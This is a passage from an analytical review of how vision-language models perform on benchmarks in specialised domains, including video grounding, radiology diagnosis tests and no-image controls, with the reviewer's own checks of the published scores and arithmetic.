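| Find the copy with unaltered colours | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Say which of two objects is larger | 97.2% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Judge how much of an object is hidden | 78.9% | 47.7% | 54.9% |
| Find the missing piece of the picture | 96.6% | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| Count the objects of one kind | 68.3% | 33.7% | 34.1% |
| Find the second-brightest copy | 99.9% | 23.6% | 61.1% |

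Counting was among the hardest tasks even though the images are ordinary photographs, which fits the second candidate explanation. People also did worst at counting, possibly because paid annotators hurry, as Rädsch and colleagues note, or because it is unclear which half-hidden bananas should be counted. The missing-piece task poses a different problem, which is comparing a fragment with its surroundings. People found it easy, but every model got fewer than half of the questions right.

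InternVL2 40B, an open model, scored exactly 0% on two tasks with four options, probably because the grading program could not read its answers rather than because of poor vision. None of the six best models had such a result.

Rädsch and colleagues emphasise the differences between domains. They report that Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores ranged from 22% on kitchens to 72% on street scenes, but most of this 50-point gap comes from the metric. Each score is the share of images for which the model got at least three quarters of the questions right, and a threshold like this magnifies small differences. In the same answers, the model got 66.6% of the questions right on kitchens and 78.0% on street scenes. If a model has a 66.6% chance of getting each of 20 questions right, independently of the others, it will get at least 15 right on 30% of the images. With a 78.0% chance per question, it will do so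 on 73%.

The remaining 11 points seem to be a real effect of the domain, because guessing would score almost the same in all seven and people scored between 92.4% and 95.2%. Clutter alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, although it varies from about three labelled objects per wildlife photograph to 31 per picture of people. Kitchens and street scenes both have about eight, yet kitchens were Gemini's worst domain and street scenes its best. The task mix may also differ slightly between domains, because not every image allowed every question. For example, a picture with one zebra can't be used to ask which of two zebras is closer.

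Domains also affected some models more than others. Qwen2-VL 72B was less than half a point behind Gemini 1.5 Pro on animals but nine points behind on people. Whatever its cause, this difference would be useful to know when choosing a model for one kind of photograph.

The experiment shows that the task can matter far more than the subject of a photograph. All seven domains consist of everyday scenes and none of the questions needs an expert, so the experiment can't establish the same for medicine or remote sensing.

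### One grounding task in five specialised domains

*AnyGroundBench* (Otsubo, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task the same but uses more specialised videos. The task is video grounding. Given a sentence such as "A mouse scratching its face with its hind paw", the model has to find when this happens and draw a box around the mouse. The benchmark has 2,042 videos of animals, industrial work, sports, surgery and public security (surveillance footage and traffic accidents). Two medical experts labelled the mouse videos, and former players helped with the American football videos.

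Otsubo and colleagues tested 23 models in three ways. In the first, the model gives only the start and end of the event. In the second, it is given the correct stretch of video and draws only the boxes. In the third, it does both. They score each answer by its overlap with the correct one. For time, the overlap is the number of seconds the two intervals share divided by the number of seconds they cover together. For boxes, it is the same ratio using areas. An answer counts as correct if the overlap is at least 0.3. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores, with boxes also scored at the stricter threshold of 0.5.

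| Domain | Average clip | Time | Boxes | Boxes, stricter | Both | Best of 23 models at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public security | 16 s | 76.0% | 93.6% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 28.4% |
| Surgery | 79 s | 47.7% | 61.7% | 6.0% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Sports | 20 s | 46.0% | 58.3% | 52.1% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Animals | 47 s | 36.3% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Industry | 55 s | 24.9% | 53.8% | 45.6% | 7.1% | 10.7% |

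Models have improved quickly at drawing boxes. GPT-4o scored only 4.4% in public security and 7.6% on animals. Even when every domain has the same task, the weakest domain depends on the measure. Industry is last for time and for boxes at the usual threshold, sports is last for both together, and surgery drops from third place to last when the boxes have to be more exact.

Scores for locating something in both time and space are low partly because the combined overlap is usually defined as the overlap in time multiplied by the average overlap of the boxes in the shared frames. An answer with 0.5 on each passes both separate tests but fails the combined one, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

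Arithmetic is only part of the explanation, though. In public security, GPT-6 Astra's average overlap was 0.46 for time and 0.81 for boxes when it did the two tasks separately. If the two were independent, doing both at once equally well would give a combined average of about 0.37, but the actual average was 0.19. Its overlap for time fell from 0.46 to 0.37, which implies that its overlap for boxes fell to roughly 0.5. Otsubo and colleagues conclude that the strongest models now struggle mainly to combine time and place, while most open models still fail at the boxes alone. If the benchmark had published only the combined score, readers could easily have mistaken this weakness for a lack of expertise.

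Conditions can differ between domains even when the task is identical. A model that always answers with the whole clip passes the time test whenever the event fills at least 30% of it. The event must last 4.8 seconds in an average public-security clip and almost 24 seconds in an average surgical one, so this guess may well succeed more often in public security. To limit costs, Otsubo and colleagues also gave the newer GPT models no more than 32 frames per video, while the Gemini models received the full video files. The GPT models therefore saw one frame every two and a half seconds in an average surgical clip and one per second in the shorter clips, which can still miss a quick scratch.

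### What a few hundred training examples changed

Each domain in *AnyGroundBench* comes with 410 to 583 training examples, which Otsubo and colleagues used to adapt two models. It is the only one of the three benchmarks that tests whether such examples help, as they should if the models lack domain knowledge.

Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, was trained first on the correct answers and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded greater overlap. The table gives its scores before and after this training.

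| Domain | Time | Boxes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public security | 46.0% → 83.6% | 3.6% → 2.4% | 0.8% → 7.2% |
| Surgery | 15.7% → 54.2% | 0.0% → 36.2% | 0.0% → 3.7% |
| Sports | 11.7% → 33.1% | 0.0% → 3.1% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Animals | 19.7% → 34.4% | 17.8% → 31.2% | 3.8% → 11.5% |
| Industry | 10.7% → 18.3% | 7.7% → 25.4% | 0.0% → 0.6% |

After training, this small model was better than GPT-6 Astra at timing events in surgery and public security, and its boxes in surgery also improved greatly. The surgical queries combine an instrument with a stage of the operation, such as "Needle holders during closure", so a model must recognize a needle holder and identify when closure begins. Missing domain knowledge is a plausible reason for the low starting score.

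A second result supports the same conclusion. Otsubo and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite its own prompt after reviewing its answers to training examples, without changing the model. In surgery, its score for boxes at the stricter threshold rose from 2.7% to 32.2%, and its combined score rose from 4.2% to 21.8%. A better prompt doesn't change the image, so the model must already have been able to see the instruments well enough. It may have learned which instrument a name refers to, or only how much of the instrument the annotators put inside the box. The latter would be knowledge of the benchmark more than of surgery.

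In sports and public security, by contrast, training hardly helped the small model draw boxes. Updating all of its parameters, instead of a small added set, worked somewhat better, but the model still scored only 5.5% in sports and 16.0% in public security. GPT-6 Astra reached 58.3% and 93.6% with no training examples, from frames no more than 512 pixels across. The frames therefore contained enough detail, and the small model's main problem was not a lack of a few hundred examples. It may be worse at picking one player out of a crowd, which would be a problem of perception.

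Examples did not always help the larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, either. Its average score for boxes fell from 43.0% to 36.7% when the prompt included two solved examples. The rewritten prompt that helped so much in surgery lowered the model's score for boxes on animals from 70.7% to 60.5%.

Even in surgery, where the models improved, it is unclear what they learned. Training can teach them what the instruments look like, but also how long a typical event lasts and where the annotators mark its start and end. The reinforcement learning also rewarded the same overlap that the benchmark measures. Testing the trained model on operations from another hospital, labelled by other annotators, would help separate knowledge of surgery from familiarity with the dataset.

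## Diagnosing disease from medical images

To diagnose a disease from an image, a radiologist has to notice an abnormality, recognise what kind of finding it is, and work out which disease could cause it. A model can fail at any of these steps, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer does not show which one. The near-chance scores on lung tissue in *HRScene* are consistent with a lack of domain knowledge, but that benchmark did not compare models with doctors. Other researchers have compared models with radiologists, tested each step separately, and trained models on large collections of scans to see what improves.

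### Fifty hard cases

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first version of RadLE, a set of difficult cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Radiologists and trainees at several institutions contributed cases, and two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each case is a single image with one unambiguous diagnosis. Readers get no medical history and must name the most specific diagnosis in one line. An exact match earns one point and a partly correct answer half a point. Because there are no answer options, guessing earns almost nothing and the scores need no correction for chance.

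Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models took the test. The models ran in their reasoning modes in August 2025, three times each.

| Reader | All cases | CT | MRI | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 79% | 98% | 89% |
| Trainees | 45% | 57% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 22% | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 35% | 22% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 19% | 33% | 22% |
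| Grok-4 | 12% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 3% |

The radiologists did far better than the trainees, which shows how much these cases depend on experience. The gap exists partly because Datta and colleagues wanted cases that separate experts from novices.

The trainees' reported scores contain an error. The trainees are listed as scoring 45% overall but at least 53% on each type of image, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. Weighting the scores for the three image types by number of cases gives an overall score of 56%. The trainees' scores by body system, which range from 52% to 59%, also suggest an overall score of about 55%. The same calculation reproduces the totals for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so the error seems to be in the human scores.

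The error makes a later result harder to interpret. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta and colleagues gave the same 50 cases to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It scored 51% in the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API, the interface for programmers. This was a large improvement on GPT-5, which had scored 26% through the API at its highest reasoning effort. But whether Gemini 3 Pro beat the trainees depends on which trainee score is right. It clearly did if they scored 45%, but if they scored 56%, it did worse than them in the web interface and about the same through the API.

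In one case, Gemini 3 Pro correctly diagnosed appendicitis and GPT-5 did not. GPT-5 could not reliably find the appendix. It considered Crohn's disease and two forms of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, and settled on a form of intussusception. Gemini 3 Pro located the appendix in the lower right of the abdomen, described a widened, fluid-filled tube with inflamed fat around it, and ruled out several similar conditions. GPT-5 almost certainly had textbook knowledge of appendicitis, so its error here probably came from misreading the image.

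More reasoning did not help GPT-5 either. Datta and colleagues ran it at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and it scored 25%, 25% and 26%, while its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds. This could happen if the model failed to extract the evidence it needed from the image, or if it lacked visual expertise.

The cases are rare or difficult, so these percentages don't estimate how often a model would be wrong in ordinary practice. With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from 20% to 42%. RadLE also makes one part of the job easier, because someone has already selected the slice that matters. A real CT or MRI examination can contain hundreds of slices, and the radiologist has to find the relevant one.

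### Version 2.0 and the cost of confident errors

The CRASH Lab released a larger version, RadLE 2.0, in 2026 and has announced a full scientific paper. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases, and the lab tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists. For each case, the model gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know".

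The main score combines accuracy with confidence. A correct diagnosis with full confidence earns full points, a wrong one with full confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. For a reader who always answers with full confidence or not at all, the rule amounts to:

score = 10 × (correct diagnoses − wrong diagnoses)

Suppose one model diagnoses all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong. It scores 10 × (120 − 80) = 400. A second model gets 105 right and 35 wrong and answers "I don't know" for the other 60. It scores 10 × (105 − 35) = 700, even though it made fewer correct diagnoses. A fully confident answer with probability p of being right earns 20p − 10 points on average, so a model should give one only if p is above 50%.

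The radiologists scored 988.7 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. A reader who answered every case with full confidence would need to get about 75% of the diagnoses right to match the radiologists' score and about 69% to match the model's, a gap of about six percentage points. The actual accuracies may differ because readers could lower their confidence or decline to answer.

The best model also depends on the measure. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to that of the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over to a human. According to the CRASH Lab, several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. The problem was greatest among open-weight models and models trained for medicine, which attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence.

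In version 1, the best model of August 2025 was 53 points behind the radiologists. Version 2.0 uses different cases, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the strongest models evidently no longer trail by that much. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since.

Other collections of hard cases still produce low scores. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real cases that a surgical trainee should be able to handle. The systems passed between 5 and 8 cases each (16% to 25%). ChatGPT 5.6 Sol was one of the two lowest, but the three-case gap between best and worst could easily be due to chance. On the 11 multiple-choice questions, six of the seven systems got exactly two right, about as many as they would get by guessing among four or five options.

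### What GPT-5 missed and what it misread

For version 1 of RadLE, Datta and colleagues worked with cognitive psychologists to classify the errors in the models' reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. They illustrated each type of error with a case from GPT-5.

| Type of error | What the image showed | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | A ureterocele, in which the end of the tube from the kidney balloons into the bladder | Missed the ballooning |
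| Over-detection | Normal kidneys, in the same image | Reported many cysts and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease |
| Mislocalization | A parasitic cyst in the right atrium of the heart | Saw a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it in the heart |
| Misinterpretation | A dislocation where the collarbone meets the shoulder blade | Noticed the raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder |
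| Premature closure | Joubert syndrome, an inherited malformation of the brain | Saw an abnormality in the brainstem and settled on a different disease that affects it |
| Contradiction | A chest X-ray with signs of overinflated lungs | Described the signs and then called the X-ray normal |

Under-detection, over-detection and mislocalization are errors of perception. In the shoulder and brain cases, GPT-5 detected a real abnormality but drew the wrong conclusion, an error that could come from missing knowledge or poor reasoning.

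The first two rows show why the final answer can be misleading. GPT-5 reported cysts that did not exist, and its diagnosis of polycystic kidney disease followed sensibly from them. Anyone who saw only the diagnosis might think that GPT-5 had instead confused two diseases of the urinary tract.

Some errors had less to do with vision. GPT-5 found both abnormal bridges between bones in one patient's foot but named only one in its answer, probably because it was prompted for a single diagnosis. It also tended to diagnose pneumonia or a blocked lung artery when the patient had a rare malformation of the blood vessels. Datta and colleagues suggest that common diseases dominate the public images used to train models. Favoring common diagnoses can be sensible in an emergency department, but it lowers the score on a test made up of unusual cases.

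Datta and colleagues wrote that perceptual errors were common, especially missed findings, but they did not publish counts. The classification therefore shows which kinds of error occur, but not how much each contributes to the 70% of points that GPT-5 lost. It also relies on reasoning traces, which may not match the computation that produced the model's answer.

### From the type of image to the diagnosis

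Asking a model separate questions about each step of a diagnosis avoids relying on its own account of those steps. *DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,789 questions about CT, MRI, ultrasound, X-ray and microscope images. Physicians wrote the questions, and a senior clinician reviewed each one. The multiple-choice questions start with the quality and type of the image, then cover organs and lesions (areas of damaged or abnormal tissue), and end with the diagnosis.

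Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest from April 2025, and concluded that accuracy drops sharply as questions get more complex. The averages of their published scores show a less regular pattern.

| Level | Typical question | Chance level | Average of 19 models | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | How noisy is the image? | 49% | 63% | 28% |
| Basic information | Is it a CT or an MRI scan? | 29% | 74% | 63% |
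| Anatomy | Which organ is this? | 27% | 49% | 30% |
| Lesion | What kind of abnormality is visible? | 25% | 45% | 27% |
| Diagnosis | Which disease does the patient have? | 24% | 47% | 31% |

Scores dropped sharply from basic information to anatomy, then stayed nearly flat. Of the 19 models, 12 did better on diagnosis than on lesions. GPT-4o, for example, got 50% on lesions and 54% on diagnosis. The models scored low on anatomy even though identifying an organ requires much less medical training than identifying a disease.

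But the levels in this part of the benchmark use different images, so the diagnosis questions may have had clearer images. In another part, Zhou and colleagues asked questions at every level about the same 487 images. They gave five models the questions separately, one after another in a conversation, and all together in a single prompt. The table shows the average accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Grok-3.

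| Question | Separately | In a conversation | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of image | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Body part | 86% | 78% | – |
| Organ | 57% | 50% | 68% |
| Lesion | 43% | 37% | 52% |
| Diagnosis | 38% | 32% | 41% |

With the same images at every level, accuracy falls at each step. The largest drop still comes early, from 86% for the body part to 57% for the organ, and the last step, from lesion to diagnosis, lowers accuracy by only about five points. If missing knowledge of diseases were the main problem, the largest drop should come at the last step. However, the number of answer options may also vary between levels, which would change the size of the drops.

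Accuracy was lowest when the questions were asked one after another in a conversation. The model's earlier answers stayed in the prompt, so a mistake about the organ could lead to a mistake about the lesion. Accuracy was highest when the model received all the questions together, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the fuller context. The questions may also have given away some of the answers, since a list of possible liver diseases reveals that the organ is the liver.

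To check whether models use the visible evidence, Zhou and colleagues digitally removed organs or lesions from some images and asked the models what was missing. On CT scans with a lesion removed, o3 answered correctly 19% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%, both worse than guessing. On CT diagnosis questions, the same models scored 52% and 71%. Zhou and colleagues call this pattern "overdiagnosis without understanding" and suspect that models learn it from images paired with reports that name the disease but not its signs.

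The low erasure scores don't prove that the models ignore lesions when they diagnose. Edited images are unusual, and noticing that a lesion is absent is a different task from recognising one that is present. Some diseases also change the appearance of a whole organ, so a model can identify them without locating a particular spot. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that a correct diagnosis means the model detected the lesion. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) adds to this doubt because it found that some questions can be answered without the image.

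### Giving the model an expert's description

If a model can diagnose a disease from its signs but can't detect those signs in an image, it should do much better when an expert describes the image in words. A study in the journal *Radiology* tested this with chest images, and expert descriptions raised the models' accuracy from 27% to 76%, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

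Once the findings were described in words, the models could evidently connect them to the right disease in most cases. The 49-point increase suggests that their earlier errors were not simply due to a lack of medical facts. Faulty knowledge or reasoning still caused at most 24% of the answers to be wrong, and some of those errors may have come from descriptions that left out something important.

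An expert's description of an image supplies visual expertise as well as visible facts, so the result does not show that the remaining problem is seeing shapes and positions. A lay person might describe a patch in the lung as a grey haze. A radiologist would know whether it is fluid, scar tissue or a normal blood vessel, and would choose words that already narrow down the diagnosis. A model that knows everything in a textbook may still lack this expertise, which it can learn only from images.

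Given this distinction, the first candidate explanation now predicts that adding medical facts to the prompt will help little if the model has already learned them, while training it on many labelled scans will help a lot. Descriptions of the scans by lay people would be a useful third condition, because they would supply the visible facts without the expertise.

In the same study, readers who saw better explanations rejected fewer of the model's correct suggestions but also accepted more of its incorrect ones. Experts were less likely to accept the incorrect suggestions.

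### Training on nearly a million brain examinations

The largest test of training on scans comes from the University of Michigan. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) assembled 961,683 CT and MRI examinations of the head and neck from about 440,000 patients, each with its radiologist's report. They trained a specialist model, Neuro-VL, on 911,506 of them and kept the most recent examinations for testing, with no patient in both groups.

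Zhao and colleagues trained the model in two main stages. They first trained a vision encoder to match examinations with the findings in their reports. The encoder processes each scan as a three-dimensional volume and combines information across neighbouring slices, then across the whole scan, and then across all scans in the examination. They then connected the encoder to Qwen3-8B, a small general language model, and trained the combined model on 740,000 questions and answers that GPT-5 models had written from the reports.

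Neuro-VL works with complete examinations instead of selected images. During the encoder's training, an examination could include up to eight scans, each with at most 48 slices of 224 × 224 pixels. The encoder divided each scan into blocks of 6 slices by 16 × 16 pixels, so a 48-slice scan gave 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 blocks. Neuro-VL merges groups of four before the language model, which would leave 392 visual tokens for the entire scan.

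Zhao and colleagues compared the models on 31,975 questions about the location, appearance and diagnosis of abnormalities, using images from Michigan and from 24 public datasets covering 21 countries. They divided the results into 17 combinations of task and data source. Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 in 16 of them, with an average lead of 15.9 percentage points. It also beat Gemma 4, a general open model from Google, in 16, with an average lead of 16.9 points.

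Neuro-VL also wrote better reports than GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4. An LLM judge compared pairs of reports with the radiologist's original, and Neuro-VL won 2.4 times as often as it lost against GPT-5.4 and five times as often as it lost against Gemma 4. The correlation between the judge and three clinical experts was 0.55, close to the 0.64 among the experts themselves.

Neuro-VL's language model has only eight billion parameters, so it is unlikely to contain more medical knowledge from text than GPT-5.4. Its advantage more plausibly comes from training on a vast number of scans paired with expert reports. The results for children fit this explanation. Neuro-VL scored 89.2% on examinations of patients under 18, compared with 61.8% for GPT-5.4 and 65.1% for Gemma 4. Its 27-point lead over GPT-5.4 is much larger than its average lead overall, perhaps because public collections contain few scans of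 children.

The models differ in more than their training data. Neuro-VL has an encoder built for three-dimensional scans, while GPT-5.4 received the slices as a series of flat pictures. Some of the gap may therefore come from GPT-5.4's difficulty combining evidence across slices, which would be a weakness in global reasoning. GPT-5 models also wrote the training questions and many of the test questions in the same way, so Neuro-VL may have benefited from a familiar style. The familiar style can't explain all of its success, because other test questions came from diagnostic labels and lesion outlines.

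Low resolution probably does not explain GPT-5.4's errors, since Neuro-VL's encoder was trained on small slices. But for the datasets with outlined lesions, Zhao and colleagues used only examinations with lesions larger than the median, so the benchmark leaves out many of the small lesions for which resolution would matter most.

Specialist training did not produce precise measurements either. Neuro-VL can be much better than a general model at recognising a brain tumour, but its average errors in estimating tumour length, width and height were between 7 and 9 millimetres.

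### Questions that suggest a disease

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a question could override the image, using 320 examinations that radiologists had reported as normal. A neutral prompt might ask the model to locate and describe any abscess. One leading version referred to "the abscess" instead, and another added that it was on the left. An answer counted as successful if the model did not claim to see any serious disease.

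| Test | Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Neuro-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal examination | Neutral | 87.7% | 96.1% |
| Normal examination | Assumes a disease | 64.1% | 95.6% |
| Normal examination | Assumes a disease and its location | 51.4% | 97.3% |
| Tumour or stroke | Names the right diagnosis | 99.6% | 95.1% |
| Tumour or stroke | Names the wrong diagnosis | 44.5% | 90.2% |

GPT-5.4 reported a serious abnormality in about one in eight normal examinations even when the prompt was neutral, and in almost half when the prompt specified a disease and its location. In one example, when given a history of fever and headache, it described a collection of infected fluid on a normal MRI scan.

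On the 246 examinations with a tumour or a stroke, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect when the prompt named the right condition and wrong more often than right when it named the other one. The model evidently relied heavily on the text. A score from only one version of the prompt would be very misleading about how well the model can distinguish a tumour from a stroke.

Neuro-VL's resistance to such prompts came from training it to check the question against the image, as well as from medical knowledge. Early versions of the model also agreed with false assumptions. Zhao and colleagues then paired questions about one patient with another patient's examination and trained the model to correct whatever did not match. This training explains part of the difference from GPT-5.4, and a general model could presumably learn the same check from far fewer scans.

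General models did better at describing how findings had changed since an earlier examination. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on this task, only six points behind a version of Neuro-VL trained for such comparisons, so having to combine two examinations did not in itself cause a general model to fail.

All of these tests used past examinations. Zhao and colleagues have begun studying how clinicians work with Neuro-VL and plan to test it on new patients, which would show whether its advantage over other models improves care.

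### Specialist and general models

A specialist model's lead over general models can disappear quickly. *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (2025) introduced NeuroVFM, an earlier specialist model trained on 5.24 million scans from the same hospital. Combined with an open language model, it outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at interpreting brain examinations. But in the 2026 comparison by Zhao and colleagues, NeuroVFM scored about seven points below GPT-5.4, a general model. Neuro-VL led GPT-5.4 by 15.9 points and NeuroVFM by 23.0.

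NeuroVFM was at a disadvantage in that test because it lists findings instead of answering questions. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave its findings to GPT-5.4, which chose the answers. So GPT-5.4 did better with the scans themselves than with NeuroVFM's descriptions of them. Experts' descriptions had greatly helped the models in the chest study, but a description can help only if it contains the relevant details and is more reliable than the model's own reading.

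Medical training can also help a general model match much larger ones. HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model with 34 billion parameters, scored 59% on diagnosis in *DrVD-Bench*, the highest of the 19 models tested. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 54%. The table compares HuatuoGPT-Vision with two general models of similar size.

| Model | Basic information | Anatomy | Lesion | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
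| HuatuoGPT-Vision 34B | 85% | 58% | 54% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 73% | 51% | 48% | 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 60% | 38% | 49% | 46% |

Its lead over both was largest for basic information and smaller for lesions and diagnosis. This suggests that medical training taught it more about image types and organ names than about signs of disease. The comparison is only approximate, because these are three different models, not one model before and after training. Two other medical models, RadFM and LLaVA-Med, scored 31% and 29% on diagnosis, little better than the 24% expected from guessing.

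A model's size can matter more than its medical training. Zhao and colleagues found that Neuro-VL's lead was larger over Google's medical model MedGemma 1.5 than over the general-purpose Gemma 4. But the MedGemma they used has four billion parameters and Gemma 4 has 31 billion, so the result shows only that medical training did not make up for the differences in size and underlying model, not that it was useless.

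Training on medical material can reduce accuracy. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested open models on the exam that doctors in Spain take to enter specialist training. The models would have passed easily, but the medically tuned ones were less accurate than their general counterparts and no better at detecting their own mistakes. Removing the clinical images did not change accuracy. An exam like this mostly tests knowledge that models can learn from text, and general models are already strong there, so further medical training adds little.

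Specialist models have a better chance on tasks that depend on expert reading of images. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, the Australian company Harrison.ai tested its own radiology model against other systems, and only its model passed a simulation of the exam that radiologists take in the United Kingdom. Like Neuro-VL, the model specialises in one branch of medicine. Broad medical tuning gives less consistent results, and the medical models in RadLE 2.0 were often wrong with high confidence. The most helpful training data seems to be a large number of real examinations with expert reports that explain what the visible findings mean.

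## Benchmark questions answered without the image

A model that names the right disease may have recognised it in the scan, or it may have picked the most likely answer from the wording of the question. Researchers check for this with a no-image test, in which they ask a benchmark's questions without the images and compare the score with the normal one. If the two scores are close, the benchmark measures little of the model's ability to use images, and any comparison of domains based on it is doubtful.

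### What four models kept

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks with the images removed. Three were medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions). The others were MMMU-Pro and the video benchmarks Video-MME and Video-MMMU. The prompts were left unchanged, so they still referred to the missing images.

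Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end. Asadi and colleagues suggest that expert-level medical questions are hard to write well, and that medicine depends more on statistics, which models can learn from text.

These shares are not corrected for chance. A model that scores 70% on VQA-RAD's 430 yes-or-no questions with images and guesses without them would keep 50/70 = 71% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues also published the number of correct answers without images for three models on three benchmarks, which makes a correction possible. The last column below divides accuracy above chance without images by accuracy above chance with them.

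| Benchmark (chance level) | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Share kept, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA (20%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA (20%) | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
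| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro (25%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro (25%) | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

Text clues clearly matter on all three benchmarks, even on MMMU-Pro, which excludes questions that text-only models could answer. But the two medical benchmarks don't stand out. Before the correction, the three models kept an average of 63% or 64% of their accuracy on each benchmark without the images. The higher figures for medicine probably come mostly from VQA-RAD, where chance is 50%.

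The counts also conflict with one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a separate run.

### Describing images that do not exist

The models rarely pointed out that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images, such as which tissue a slide shows, and used GPT-5 to judge the replies. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 said the missing slide showed kidney tissue, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it showed heart muscle and described its branching fibres.

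Such replies are another reason to be cautious about how Radiology's Last Exam classifies errors. The models had the images in that test, but a detailed description of a finding doesn't prove that the finding came from the image.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from the benchmark's public training set, with the images removed. On held-out questions, the model outscored every leading VLM they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than ten percentage points.

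The original Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have been trained on the test questions. It must have learned regularities in the wording of the benchmark's questions and answers. For instance, if the correct option tended to be longer or more cautious than the others, a model could learn to choose it without knowledge of X-rays.

The comparison was uneven, because the radiologists and the general models had not trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. The result shows that it is possible to top this benchmark without the images, but not that the general models got their scores that way. The risk is greater for specialist models, because their developers often train and test them on two parts of the same dataset. A higher score may then reflect patterns in the dataset as much as better reading of scans.

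### What happened when the model had to guess

Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 after telling it that the image had been removed and that it should make its best guess. Its accuracy was lower with this instruction than without it on all three benchmarks they tried. In MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the instruction in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times.

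Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model works differently when it answers as though an image exists, picking up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it has been told to guess. A simpler possibility is that a model told to guess works through the question less thoroughly. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Benchmark developers often look for text-answerable questions by telling a model to guess, and under either explanation this method will miss some of them.

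Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned something about the test during training. The standard prompts in the study all named the benchmark, so neutral prompts might produce lower scores.

### How text clues can reverse two domains

Suppose a model answers 100 X-ray questions and 100 satellite questions, each with four options. It can answer 60 of the X-ray questions and 20 of the satellite questions correctly from the text alone. The rest require the image, and the model gets 40% of those X-ray questions and 65% of those satellite questions right.

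| | X-rays | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from the text | 60 | 20 |
| Correct from the image | 40% of 40 = 16 | 65% of 80 = 52 |
| Normal score | 76% | 72% |
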